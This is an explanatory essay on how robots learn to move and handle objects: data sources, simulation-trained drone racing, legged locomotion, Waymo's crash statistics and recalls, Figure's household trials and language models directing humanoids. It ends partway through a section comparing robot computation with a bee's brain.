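Simulation is the easiest way to gather experience, since a simulated robot can practise thousands of times faster than a real one. It works well for flying, walking and backflips. Goldberg considers it unreliable for handling objects, because a grip depends on friction, tiny deformations and surface details that nobody can measure precisely. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

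Some methods avoid simulating those forces. *Real2Render2Real* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Goldberg's group, describes a method that scans an object, tracks how it moves in one human demonstration and renders thousands of realistic variations. The results suggest that models trained this way can match models trained on 150 demonstrations by people operating a robot. The method produces many more training images but adds no information about contact forces.

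Video of people is the most plentiful source. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, roughly a third of Goldberg's target. Goldberg objects that a flat image doesn't show exactly how fingers and objects move in three dimensions, and that computer vision won't solve this in the foreseeable future. Developers have made progress without solving it. About four fifths of Open-HumanWAM's hours come from internet video with estimated wrist positions. Ma and colleagues discarded more than half of their original 104,000 hours, including clips where a hand seemed to jump or hardly moved. They then reduced each hand to eight numbers that a simple robot gripper can also use: three for position, four for orientation and one for the distance between thumb and index finger.

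That format leaves out most of what fingers do. *EgoStudy* (2026) kept fingertip positions but still found that adding human video improved predictions of wrist movement more than predictions of finger movement. O'Shei (2026) notes in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that video also contains no joint forces or touch.

Human data can supplement a small amount of robot data. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an experiment in which people recorded 1,400 demonstrations per hour with their own hands, compared with 135 with a robot. Two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data gave better results than three hours of robot data. But in another experiment the paper cites, the robot performed worse when the share of human data was too high.

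The third source is remote operation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records it. The recordings fit the robot's body exactly because they come from that body, but they are slow and expensive to make, and the operator often can't feel what the robot touches. According to Potter, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Goldberg complains that eight hours of this work yields only eight hours of data, but many people can work at once. If each operator recorded 2,000 hours a year, 100,000 operators would reach 880 million hours in about four and a half years. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, wages would total nearly $18 billion, excluding the cost of robots. The 100,000 years therefore measure total labour, and how long the collection takes depends on how much someone is willing to spend.

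The fourth source of data is robots already at work. Their data come from real objects and real mistakes, and customers pay for the work that produces them. But a robot has to be good enough to sell before it can collect such data, and most industrial robots repeat one motion, so their data vary little. General-purpose robots would collect more varied data, but developers need varied data to build them. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects robots to break this circle as they improve. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he gives 2030 as a median estimate for robots that can run a household alone.

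Combining data sources can make the gap almost disappear in a calculation. The robot-GPT post starts from 70,000 robot-years and divides by 1,000 robots, then by 10 for simulation and by 10 again for human video, which leaves 0.7 years. The post identifies the assumption that these savings multiply as the weak point. If simulation and video both leave out the forces between a gripper and an object, more of both won't supply them.

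### Will data be enough?

Six roboticists debated this at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, with Goldberg as moderator. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the debate alongside Goldberg's editorial.

In a debate described in MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for training robots on data. Rus said that equations work in controlled settings but fail in places like kitchens, and that nobody can derive laundry folding from first principles. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As the training data grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, which engineers previously had to program by hand.

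Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL countered that robot data are scarce while the variety of physical tasks is endless. MIT's Leslie Kaelbling worried about systems that "work, until they suddenly don't", and wanted models that explain why a robot succeeds. Her objection would apply even if data were plentiful. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining the two approaches, and Tedrake also thought robotics would probably need both.

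Goldberg also accepts that learning from data will eventually prevail, and proposes getting there sooner through what the editorial calls good old-fashioned engineering. If a robot's hand must reach a certain point, geometry can give the joint angles, so a network doesn't have to learn them from examples. Engineers can test and repair each such module separately. A robot that combines these modules with learned ones can become reliable enough to sell, and then collect the missing data as it works. Goldberg gives Waymo's taxis and Ambi's sorting machines as examples, though both still need human help when something goes wrong.

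It's a sensible way to start, but it no longer looks like the only one. Three months after the editorial, Generalist announced that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week from homes and workplaces, and it didn't have to sell useful robots first. At that rate it would need about 1,700 years to reach 880 million hours, so the announcement makes sense only if robots can learn from far less. GEN-1's results suggest they can for some simple tasks. Generalist says other tasks fall short of 99% reliability, and some would need even more than that to be useful.

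### Copying what one robot has learned

If training a policy takes S hours of experience, N robots share the result, and each robot needs A hours to adapt to its own circumstances, then

experience per robot = S/N + A.

GEN-1's half a million hours, plus one hour for each of 20 tasks, add up to 500,020 hours. A single robot would account for all of them. Divided among 32 identical robots, the total is less per robot than the 16,000 waking hours of a four-year-old, and among 10,000 robots it is 50 hours each. Even Goldberg's 880 million hours, divided among a million robots, would be 880 hours each, or about five weeks of practice around the clock.

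Animals likewise spread the trial and error of evolution across many individuals, since every bee inherits rules that evolved in earlier generations. They can't pass on what they learn in this way. A bee's dance can tell other bees where to find flowers, but it can't give them the dancer's memory of the route, and a skilled forager's experience is lost when it dies.

Copying doesn't reduce A. Each robot still has to learn the layout of its own building, and wear will gradually make two identical grippers behave differently. Copying a skill between robots with different bodies is harder still, because the same grasp may require different movements. Some learning does carry over. Davison describes a robot that could pick up a Coke can after training that included other robots' data, although its own data contained no Coke cans. If the finer details of grasping don't carry over as well, developers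 will have to repeat that part of the training for each new design, and N will include only the robots that share that design.

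## Where have learning machines matched animals or people at movement?

Four-legged robots can now cross rough ground using control policies trained in simulation, and in 2025 a drone flown by such a policy beat three world champions in a race. Driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although California has barred one company's cars from its freeways. All these machines perform much better in the conditions their developers prepared them for than in other conditions.

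### How a policy learns to move in simulation

The drone that beat the champions ran MonoRace, a system from the Delft laboratory that also built Bee-Nav. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's training, and most of the steps are typical of the field.

Training starts with a simulator. Theirs represents the drone by 17 numbers: its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, and the speeds of its four motors. Every hundredth of a simulated second, the program works out the forces on the drone and updates these numbers. For velocity the rule is

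new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × 0.01 s,

so a drone accelerating at 30 metres per second squared gains 0.3 metres per second at each step.

The policy receives 24 numbers, which describe the drone's motion and the positions of the next two gates, and it outputs a command for each motor. The reward is roughly

reward = progress towards the next gate + bonus for passing it − penalties.

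In most of the team's training runs, a metre of progress earned one point, so a drone flying straight at a gate at 20 metres per second earned 0.2 points per step. A drone that hit a gate lost ten points, and the attempt ended. The team added a penalty for abrupt motor commands after an early policy kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum. This switching overheats real motors, but the simulated motors didn't overheat, so training had not discouraged it.

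An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy. While the policy flies, a second network learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. If an action leads to more reward than predicted, PPO makes that action more likely, but limits how far each update can change the policy. The second network is needed only during training, so the real drone carries only the policy.

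To narrow the reality gap, Bahnam and colleagues randomized the simulated drone's thrust, drag and motor response at the start of every attempt, mostly within 40 to 50% of the measured values. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) reports tests of this method on two real drones of different sizes. Policies trained without randomization failed on the real drones. More randomization made the drones more robust but also slower, because a policy that has to suit many drones can't get the most out of any one of them.

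*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a different approach, used for an earlier racing system called Swift. The researchers flew the real drone for about 50 seconds in a hall with motion-tracking cameras and measured how its movements and its own position estimates differed from the simulation. Then they added those differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. In their simulated tests, a policy that relied on randomization alone couldn't complete a lap under realistic conditions. MonoRace later won real races with randomization, so the earlier failure was probably due more to that particular policy than to randomization itself.

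The last step is to load the policy onto the real machine, usually without any more training.

### Walking and running

Legged robots learn in much the same way (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*). The policy usually sets target positions for the joints 50 to 200 times per second, and a faster controller turns these into torques. A typical policy learns from thousands of hours of simulated experience.

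Learned policies are usually compared with engineered controllers, which plan each movement using a simplified model of the robot. These controllers work very well when the model is accurate, but they have to plan in real time, so the model must stay simple, and the robot becomes less reliable when the ground behaves unexpectedly. Learned policies cope better with such disturbances. This shows that they have overtaken older robot controllers, but matching an animal such as a goat is a much higher standard.

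A robot without cameras can tell from its joints and balance that unfamiliar ground is slippery or uneven, but only after stepping on it. Cameras let it see a gap or a stair in advance. Developers can feed the images straight into the policy or first turn them into a map of ground heights, as *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) explains. But according to *PROOF* (2026), these methods usually depend on simulated images being close to real ones, and the two can differ in the richness of the scene, the way the camera forms an image, and the noise. A robot may therefore misjudge what it sees on unfamiliar ground, where seeing ahead would help most.

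By mid-2026, Frey and colleagues judged that robots walked reliably on flat ground and increasingly managed rough terrain and terrain with gaps. In parkour experiments, robots combined several learned skills to get past gaps, high obstacles and narrow spaces. Simulators still couldn't reproduce feet tangling in vegetation and had trouble modelling soft ground and cluttered places. The robots also had little understanding of what they were stepping on. A loose stone can have the same shape as a firm one, and people use many clues besides shape to choose a foothold.

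Commercial use reflects these limits. Legged robots have delivered parcels and food to homes, but people controlled them remotely for part of the work. Quadrupeds did well in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration competition held from 2019 to 2021, and most finalist teams used them.

Learned policies can also get a robot back on its feet after a fall, but that is easier than continuing to walk with a broken leg, which many animals can do. Frey and colleagues note that legged robots can work for longer than drones, but list energy, heat and reliability among the main obstacles to using legged robots in space. Nobody can yet guarantee that a learned policy is safe. Mathematical methods can prove that a robot will stay out of dangerous states, but only for much simpler behaviour than the best robots can already produce.

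The policies are small, with fewer than 10 million adjustable numbers. A robot that used each number once per decision and made 200 decisions a second would need about 4 billion FLOP/s, less than a third of the middle estimate for a bee's whole brain. Processing camera images and building maps would add to this.

### Racing drones against champions

Drone racing allows a much more direct comparison, because human pilots and programs can fly nearly identical aircraft around the same course. Autonomous drones have improved quickly. Bahnam and colleagues report that the top speed at the first autonomous racing competition, in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second. Their own drone reached 28 metres per second in 2025.

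Swift was the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions. Kaufmann and colleagues raced it against three champions, who had a week to practise, over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower.

Some of Swift's advantage came from its hardware. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and its motion sensors measured acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. But the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second as Swift's. Swift was also fast because it took tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimized its path over a longer stretch of the course than people do, since pilots plan only about one gate ahead.

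The hall also mattered because its motion-tracking cameras had supplied the data for refining the simulator. *On Your Own* (2025) describes another drone that beat professional pilots in a hall with such cameras but was only competitive with a champion in a hall without them.

The organizers of the Abu Dhabi race in April 2025 banned external tracking and precise measurement of the course. They supplied the drones, each with a single cheap camera and a motion sensor. Each drone had to fly two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) gives the total course length as 170 metres.

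MonoRace, an autonomous racing drone, beat three human world champions in successive knockout races. It finished the first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent has a recorded finishing time. No time is listed for either side in the final, so presumably neither drone completed the course and MonoRace got further. Two of the three pilots finished other heats, in 19.7 to 24.1 seconds. MonoRace was therefore clearly faster, but three races are too few to estimate how often it would win.

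Its developers also had to choose between speed and reliability. The policy that won the time trial for AI teams completed five of its seven flights, while the most reliable policy completed 88% of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds. A loose cable corrupted many of the drone's camera images, but the drone could still finish with half of them unusable. When 75% were bad, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed one gate before crashing into another.

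MonoRace relies on prior information about the gates' shape and rough positions, whereas a person can adapt to a new gate shape without training. MonoRace also can't detect other drones. In a separate race with four autonomous drones flying at once, it flew into another team's drone and came third.

Researchers have since tried to have systems learn more of the task from images. *Dream to Fly* (Romero, Shenai and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to race a drone using only camera pixels. But according to *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025), in the real flights a computer generated those images from motion-tracking data, and some of the computation took place off the drone.

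SkyDreamer does all its computing on board the drone. One network marks which pixels belong to gates, and a second turns the resulting 64-by-64-pixel outline into motor commands. The drone also measures its rotation and motor speeds, so it doesn't rely on the camera alone. During training, the system learns a model that predicts how its situation will change after each command. It then trains its policy on those predictions, 0.18 seconds at a time, which reduces the amount of simulated flying it needs.

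SkyDreamer completed all 75 recorded laps of three small courses, though Verraest and colleagues left out one flight that stopped because of a faulty setting. On a larger course, it succeeded on five of six flights and reached 21 metres per second. When a weak battery cut the motors' top speed by about 30%, the drone adjusted its path and kept flying. It still needed information about the course in advance, and at one site the team had to cover part of the room that looked like a gate. Verraest and colleagues think it probably performs at champion level, but it hasn't raced a champion.

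| System | Best result | Simulated practice | Main onboard computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Won 15 of 25 races against three champions | 120 million steps | Jetson TX2 |
| MonoRace | Beat three champions in a knockout | No total reported | Jetson Orin NX and a microcontroller |
| SkyDreamer | Flew at up to 21 metres per second, without human opponents | 17 to 35 million steps | Jetson Orin NX |

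These races last well under a minute. They show that an autonomous drone can match or beat the best human pilots in speed and precision on a known course, but they don't test endurance, which depends on the same batteries whether a person or a program is flying.

### Driving on public roads

Driverless cars drive for hours at a time in far less controlled surroundings. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, compared its cars' injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. Its cars had 841 fewer, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

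Waymo's cars had an estimated 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Human drivers would therefore have had about 841 / 0.82 = 1,026 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 185, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. Chance would typically shift a total of 185 by about 14, so luck can't explain the difference. The main uncertainty is whether the human estimate describes the same kinds of road and traffic. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, also cautions that the result depends on the method, and adds that the difference was larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

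An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The two analyses give different figures but reach the same conclusion, so it is hard to doubt that the cars are safer than people on the roads they normally use.

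Waymo's robotaxis are much worse at some unusual situations. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The state acted after three cars drove into an active construction zone and, a day later, another drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The state's motor vehicle department called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety".

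Waymo then issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which had happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. The other was for cars failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. By the end of November, the company had fixed one of the problems and was still working on the other. Waymo had issued an earlier recall for a similar mistake to the lane incidents, after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

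Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents, so they don't change its injury statistics. An average over hundreds of millions of miles is a poor guide to rare situations, even when the same mistake could kill a road worker. The average is still the right figure for deciding whether to take a robotaxi across town, but the freeway incidents are better evidence of how a machine will behave somewhere new.

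Deaths are harder to assess than injuries. There is a little over one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so the expected number over 271 million miles is only about three, which is too few to measure a large improvement with any confidence.

### Did the machines close the gap or outspend it?

The drones practised in simulation for less time than a summer worker bee lives, which is about six weeks, or 1,000 hours. At SkyDreamer's 90 steps per second, 17 million steps take about 52 hours and 35 million take about 108. If each of Swift's steps lasted a hundredth of a second, as in MonoRace's simulator, its 120 million steps would take about 330 hours. The drones spent all their time learning to race, though, while a bee also has to learn where its flowers are.

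The pilots who raced Swift needed much less practice on its course. The most active of them recorded 469 laps. Even at an average of only 10 metres per second, that is about an hour of flying, compared with 330 hours for Swift. The pilots already had years of experience, whereas Swift's policy started from nothing. But Swift's extra practice took little real time, since its first 100 million training steps ran in 50 minutes on a workstation.

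SkyDreamer used less simulated flying than this but far more computation. Its training on the small courses took about 50 hours on part of a data-centre graphics processor. Some of that time went on learning to interpret images, which Swift's policy didn't have to do. The 52 hours of simulated flying also exclude the practice inside SkyDreamer's learned model. Developers can evidently reduce simulated flying by using more computation, so a low count of simulated hours doesn't show that a machine learns as efficiently as an animal.

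For walking, the experience gap is larger. At 5,000 hours, a simulated robot would have practised for about seven months without rest, whereas a colt, with evolution's help, walks within hours of birth. Verraest and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wu and colleagues taught a real robot to walk with one hour of practice and no simulator. That is close to the colt, but Frey and colleagues say that methods which need less data haven't yet proved effective for legged robots in general. An hour of practice may be enough for walking across a room but far too little for crossing a hillside.

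How MonoRace's computation compares with an animal's depends on which parts of the machine one counts. Its policy has about 10,000 adjustable numbers and runs 500 times a second on a microcontroller. This takes roughly 10 million FLOP/s, about a thousandth of the middle estimate for a bee's brain. But the policy only has to turn a known position and speed into motor commands. Working out the position from camera images requires the Orin NX, which draws 10 to 25 watts.

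The racing drones beat human pilots while using hardly any more power for computing than a pilot's 20-watt brain. That is still at least 100,000 times as much power as a bee's brain uses, which is 100 microwatts.

Cars can spare much more power for computing. An electric car that uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours per mile at an average of 20 miles per hour draws 6 kilowatts. Adding a hypothetical 1-kilowatt computer would shorten its range by only about 14%, even though the computer would use 50 times as much power as a driver's brain. Waymo also puts more into sensing than a person can. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras aren't enough and that several kinds of sensor are indispensable.

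The fleet has also driven 271 million miles, nearly 350 times as far as a person would drive in a lifetime (60 years at 13,000 miles a year). These are miles in service, and only some of them may have helped to train the software. Each of the 4,488 cars averaged about 60,000 miles, which is less than five years of driving for a person.

These machines did their jobs without being as efficient as animals. That counts against P3, the premise that machines can't be dangerous until the efficiency gap closes, at least for short flights and for driving on familiar roads. But a robot won't learn to free its foot from tangled vegetation by spending more hours in a simulator that has none. Swift never practised recovering from a crash and couldn't carry on after one, whereas the human pilots sometimes could.

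## How well do robots handle objects in unfamiliar places?

Robots do well at drone racing and driving, where they avoid touching anything, but they are much less reliable at tasks that require contact. A household robot has to touch almost everything it works with. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of their chores in 30 homes that were new to them. General-purpose language models can now direct robots, although their developers built them mainly for other work.

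### From a camera image to a movement

The robots in those homes run a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The network cuts each image into small patches, then converts the patches and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers called tokens. Its layers combine the tokens, so that the instruction "pick up the red cup" gives the patches showing a red cup more influence on the output. The output is a short sequence of target positions for the robot's joints or hands, and simpler controllers drive the motors to reach them.

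Most of the training is imitation. The network receives a recorded image and instruction and predicts the next movements. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that its prediction is closer to what the person or robot in the recording did.

Some of these models output movements the way a chatbot outputs words. They divide each joint's range into steps and produce one token per joint. This works for a simple arm, but the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid common in research, has 29 joints, so at 200 commands per second it would need 5,800 tokens per second. Figure's *Helix* describes a model that avoids this by outputting joint positions as continuous numbers.

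Helix also divides the work between a slow network and a fast one. According to Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, the slow network has about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times per second. It passes a summary to the fast network, which has 80 million parameters and adjusts the arms, torso, head and fingers 200 times per second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version, which adds a 10-million-parameter controller that coordinates the whole body 1,000 times per second. Figure trained that controller entirely in simulation, much as other developers train walking robots.

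Predicting several movements at once saves computation but makes the robot slower to react. If a policy outputs 50 positions at a time and the robot moves through 50 per second, the policy has to run only once per second. But if an object slips between runs, the robot continues the planned movements as if it were still holding the object.

### Why handling is harder than moving about

Picking up a cup shows the problem. Two fingers press on the cup from opposite sides, each with force N. If the cup has mass m, g is the acceleration of gravity and μ measures the friction between finger and cup, the cup stays up only if

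2μN ≥ mg, so N ≥ mg / 2μ.

A full paper cup of 300 grams weighs about 2.9 newtons. If a robot grips it between two fingers and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each finger needs 7.4 newtons. A cup that crumples at 6 newtons is therefore easy to hold when dry, but when wet it would crumple before the grip was firm enough to lift it, so the robot would have to support it from below.

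A camera can't measure the friction coefficient μ or the gripping force N. At best, it can show that the cup is already slipping, which leaves little time to react. A cup in free fall drops 8 centimetres in an eighth of a second, roughly the interval between two runs of Helix's slow network. People feel the first slip in their fingertips and tighten their grip before the cup has visibly moved.

Cloth is difficult in a different way, because its shape changes whenever the robot touches it. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* points out that a towel has no fixed geometry to memorize and no single correct place to grasp it, and that a slight slip of a finger can make it bunch up or fall. A robot that misses the corner of a towel by a centimetre may have to start again, whereas a walking robot that misplaces a foot by a centimetre usually just takes another step.

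Robots can already handle objects for long periods if the place and the objects stay the same. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts during a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory in 2025. It did this in about 1,250 operating hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. The parts were always for the same welding job, and BMW put up extra barriers to keep people away from the robot.

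### Thirty unfamiliar homes

For its 2026 trials, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running its Helix 2.5 model to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds, according to its chief executive (Adcock, 2026). *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rules. Figure collected no training data in those homes, and its task training included none of the toys, towels or bedding used in the trials. Before each trial, people scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding without following a fixed pattern.

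The robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, and Figure tuned a separate copy of the model for each. So the trials measure how well a practised chore transfers to a new place and new objects. They don't show that a robot could walk into a home and do a chore it had never practised.

A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore. A folded towel that missed the basket counted as a failure, and so did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. If each step of a chore succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. The last column of the table uses this formula to calculate p from the completion rate.

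| Chore | Completed | Completed without pretraining on human data | What had to go right | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) | 2 pillows, 2 corners of the blanket | 91% |
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) | 4 towels | 89% |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) | 13 to 15 toys | 94% |

Tidying has the lowest completion rate because there were so many toys, even though the robots probably handled single toys best. To clear 99% of rooms, a robot could fail on only about one toy in 1,400, compared with one in 16 now. These figures are rough because they assume that failures are independent, whereas a cramped room makes every toy harder to reach. A household might accept a robot that leaves one toy on the floor, but it would be less willing to accept the same error rate on wine glasses.

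The robots were also slow at some of the work. The rules allowed one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which a robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half. When its first grasp of the last object failed, it tried again from another angle. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

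The table's third column gives the most informative comparison in the trials, between two versions of the model with the same design and the same practice at the chores. Only one had first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of videos of people at work. This pretraining raised the number of successes in 420 trials from 35 to 237. Figure's previous model had needed data from the place where it would work. Ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5, across all 30 homes, matched that model's success rate at a single site with half as much task data. This is a gain in sample efficiency on the new chores, although it required a very large amount of recorded human experience.

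In an older experiment, Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model, released in April 2025, several times, leaving out a different source of data each time. Without pictures and text from the web, the robot completed familiar tasks about as often (82% of the time instead of 83%), but it followed instructions involving unfamiliar objects correctly only 80% of the time instead of 94%. Leaving out data from robots in many other homes lowered those rates to 57% and 33%. This suggests that web data helped the robot work out which object a person meant, while its skill at moving objects came from robot data.

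No outside group ran the Helix 2.5 trials, though Adcock posted four hours of video from the homes. Figure says that it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics. Its rival 1X plans to use people where its robots still fail. According to Salvador, buyers of 1X's home robot NEO can book a remote expert to supervise it through chores it doesn't know. How well such a chore goes depends on the operator as well as the robot.

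### Language models that direct robots

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as a general model for work on computers. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the results were "astonishingly good" after five attempts, each of which the model could inspect through a camera.

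Painting doesn't require much precision, because a bridge is still recognisable when a brush stroke is a few millimetres off. In another arm test that gave a better idea of its precision, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to Jiqizhixin's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Astra chose where the hand should go, and conventional software calculated the joint angles. The puzzle is harder because a block can be a few centimetres off centre and still land in the bowl, while the puzzle piece has to be positioned almost exactly and the hand then has to respond to resistance from the edge of the slot.

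*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses Astra to direct a whole humanoid. Engineers usually put a trained vision-language-action model between the network that reasons about a task and the controller that moves the body. The team, from Stanford and Caltech, left out this model and had Astra choose from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down or opening a drawer. To open a drawer, the robot lines itself up with the handle, hooks a hand on it and walks backwards. Each skill returns a result to Astra, which can then try again or change its plan.

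Unlike Bee-Nav, which works without a map, HomeBody relies heavily on one. The robot first explores the room with cameras and a laser scanner, and Astra uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of it. When a person in the kitchen asked for their medicine, which was out of sight, Astra used stored images to work out which drawer it was in. The robot fetched the medicine, handed it over and threw away a spoiled carton. In another task, it gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and discarded old cartons. The team had no training data from that kitchen. These two recorded tasks show that the method can work, but not how often it fails. It is also slow. The clip of the robot taking an object out of a drawer is sped up 4 to 14 times.

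The best evidence on success rates comes from simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 new scenes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

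The results varied widely between tasks. Every model walked to its goal every time. GPT-6.2 Astra played every melody on a toy piano, got every sum right on an abacus, and fitted a part onto a cart in all ten attempts. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. By contrast, Figure's robots had folded towels in real homes two months earlier. A specialized model that has practiced a chore still has a large advantage over a general one that works it out from a few attempts.

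Astra looks better in other tests. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote that switching his laboratory's robot software to Astra raised its scores on all its benchmarks to about 99% overnight (Xu, 2026, *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*). But benchmark scores depend heavily on the test conditions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model on 12 benchmarks for arms, humanoids, wheeled robots and dexterous hands. To find its upper limit, the researchers let it study examples from the training data and gave it up to ten times the usual number of steps, so a robot could earn full marks while taking too many steps to be useful in practice. They concluded that Astra was broadly competent at controlling bodies but not yet reliable or efficient enough for practical use.

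OpenAI seems to have drawn a more optimistic conclusion. In November 2026 it dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers into its general model divisions. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) links the change partly to Astra's results in simulation.

### The dexterity objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, argued in the 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots won't learn to use their hands well by watching videos of people, because the videos don't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match, despite being able to see and already knowing how. Machines learned to recognize speech and images from huge datasets,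 but no comparable dataset exists for touch.

The best counterargument is that robots keep succeeding at tasks that seemed to need more dexterity than they had. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, published a set of challenges for humanoids, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. Robots beat the challenges within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Figure's comparison is also hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Brooks's claim, since pretraining on human video made the robots nearly seven times as successful at manual chores.

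However, Figure trained the robots on the chores themselves as well as on video, and since Helix 02 its policy has taken input from fingertip touch sensors and cameras in the palms. A company that accepts Brooks's point about touch can add sensors, but it would then have to collect touch data with robots or instrumented gloves, which is slower than collecting videos.

The chores that robots have managed in unfamiliar homes also require little sense of touch. Pillows and soft toys don't break, and a robot can squeeze them much harder than necessary, so in the cup formula the gap between too little force and too much is very wide. The puzzle-piece task, which Astra failed 18 times in 20, has hardly any such margin. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score at fitting the part onto the cart may mean that robots are getting better at tight fits, but it came from a simulator, where contact forces are least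 trustworthy. Brooks's objection therefore still looks strong for fragile objects and tight fits, but much weaker for general tidying. A trial like Figure's, with wet glasses instead of towels, would be a fair test of it.

### More capability for more computation

As robots have gained these abilities, the computation behind each movement has grown. A dense network, one that uses all its parameters every time, performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. For a model with 62 billion parameters, the size of one that Amazon has built for robots, that comes to

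2 × 62 × 10⁹ = 1.24 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

At the middle estimate of 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a bee's brain would take about ten seconds to do as much computation as the model does for one token, which may be only part of a word. In that time a bee can approach a flower, land and start feeding. If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning before it decides where to move a hand, the decision takes as much computation as a bee's brain does in 16 minutes.

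Smaller robot models also need a lot of computation by this standard. The next table uses the published sizes of Helix's two networks and Helix 02's whole-body controller, and counts only one token per run.

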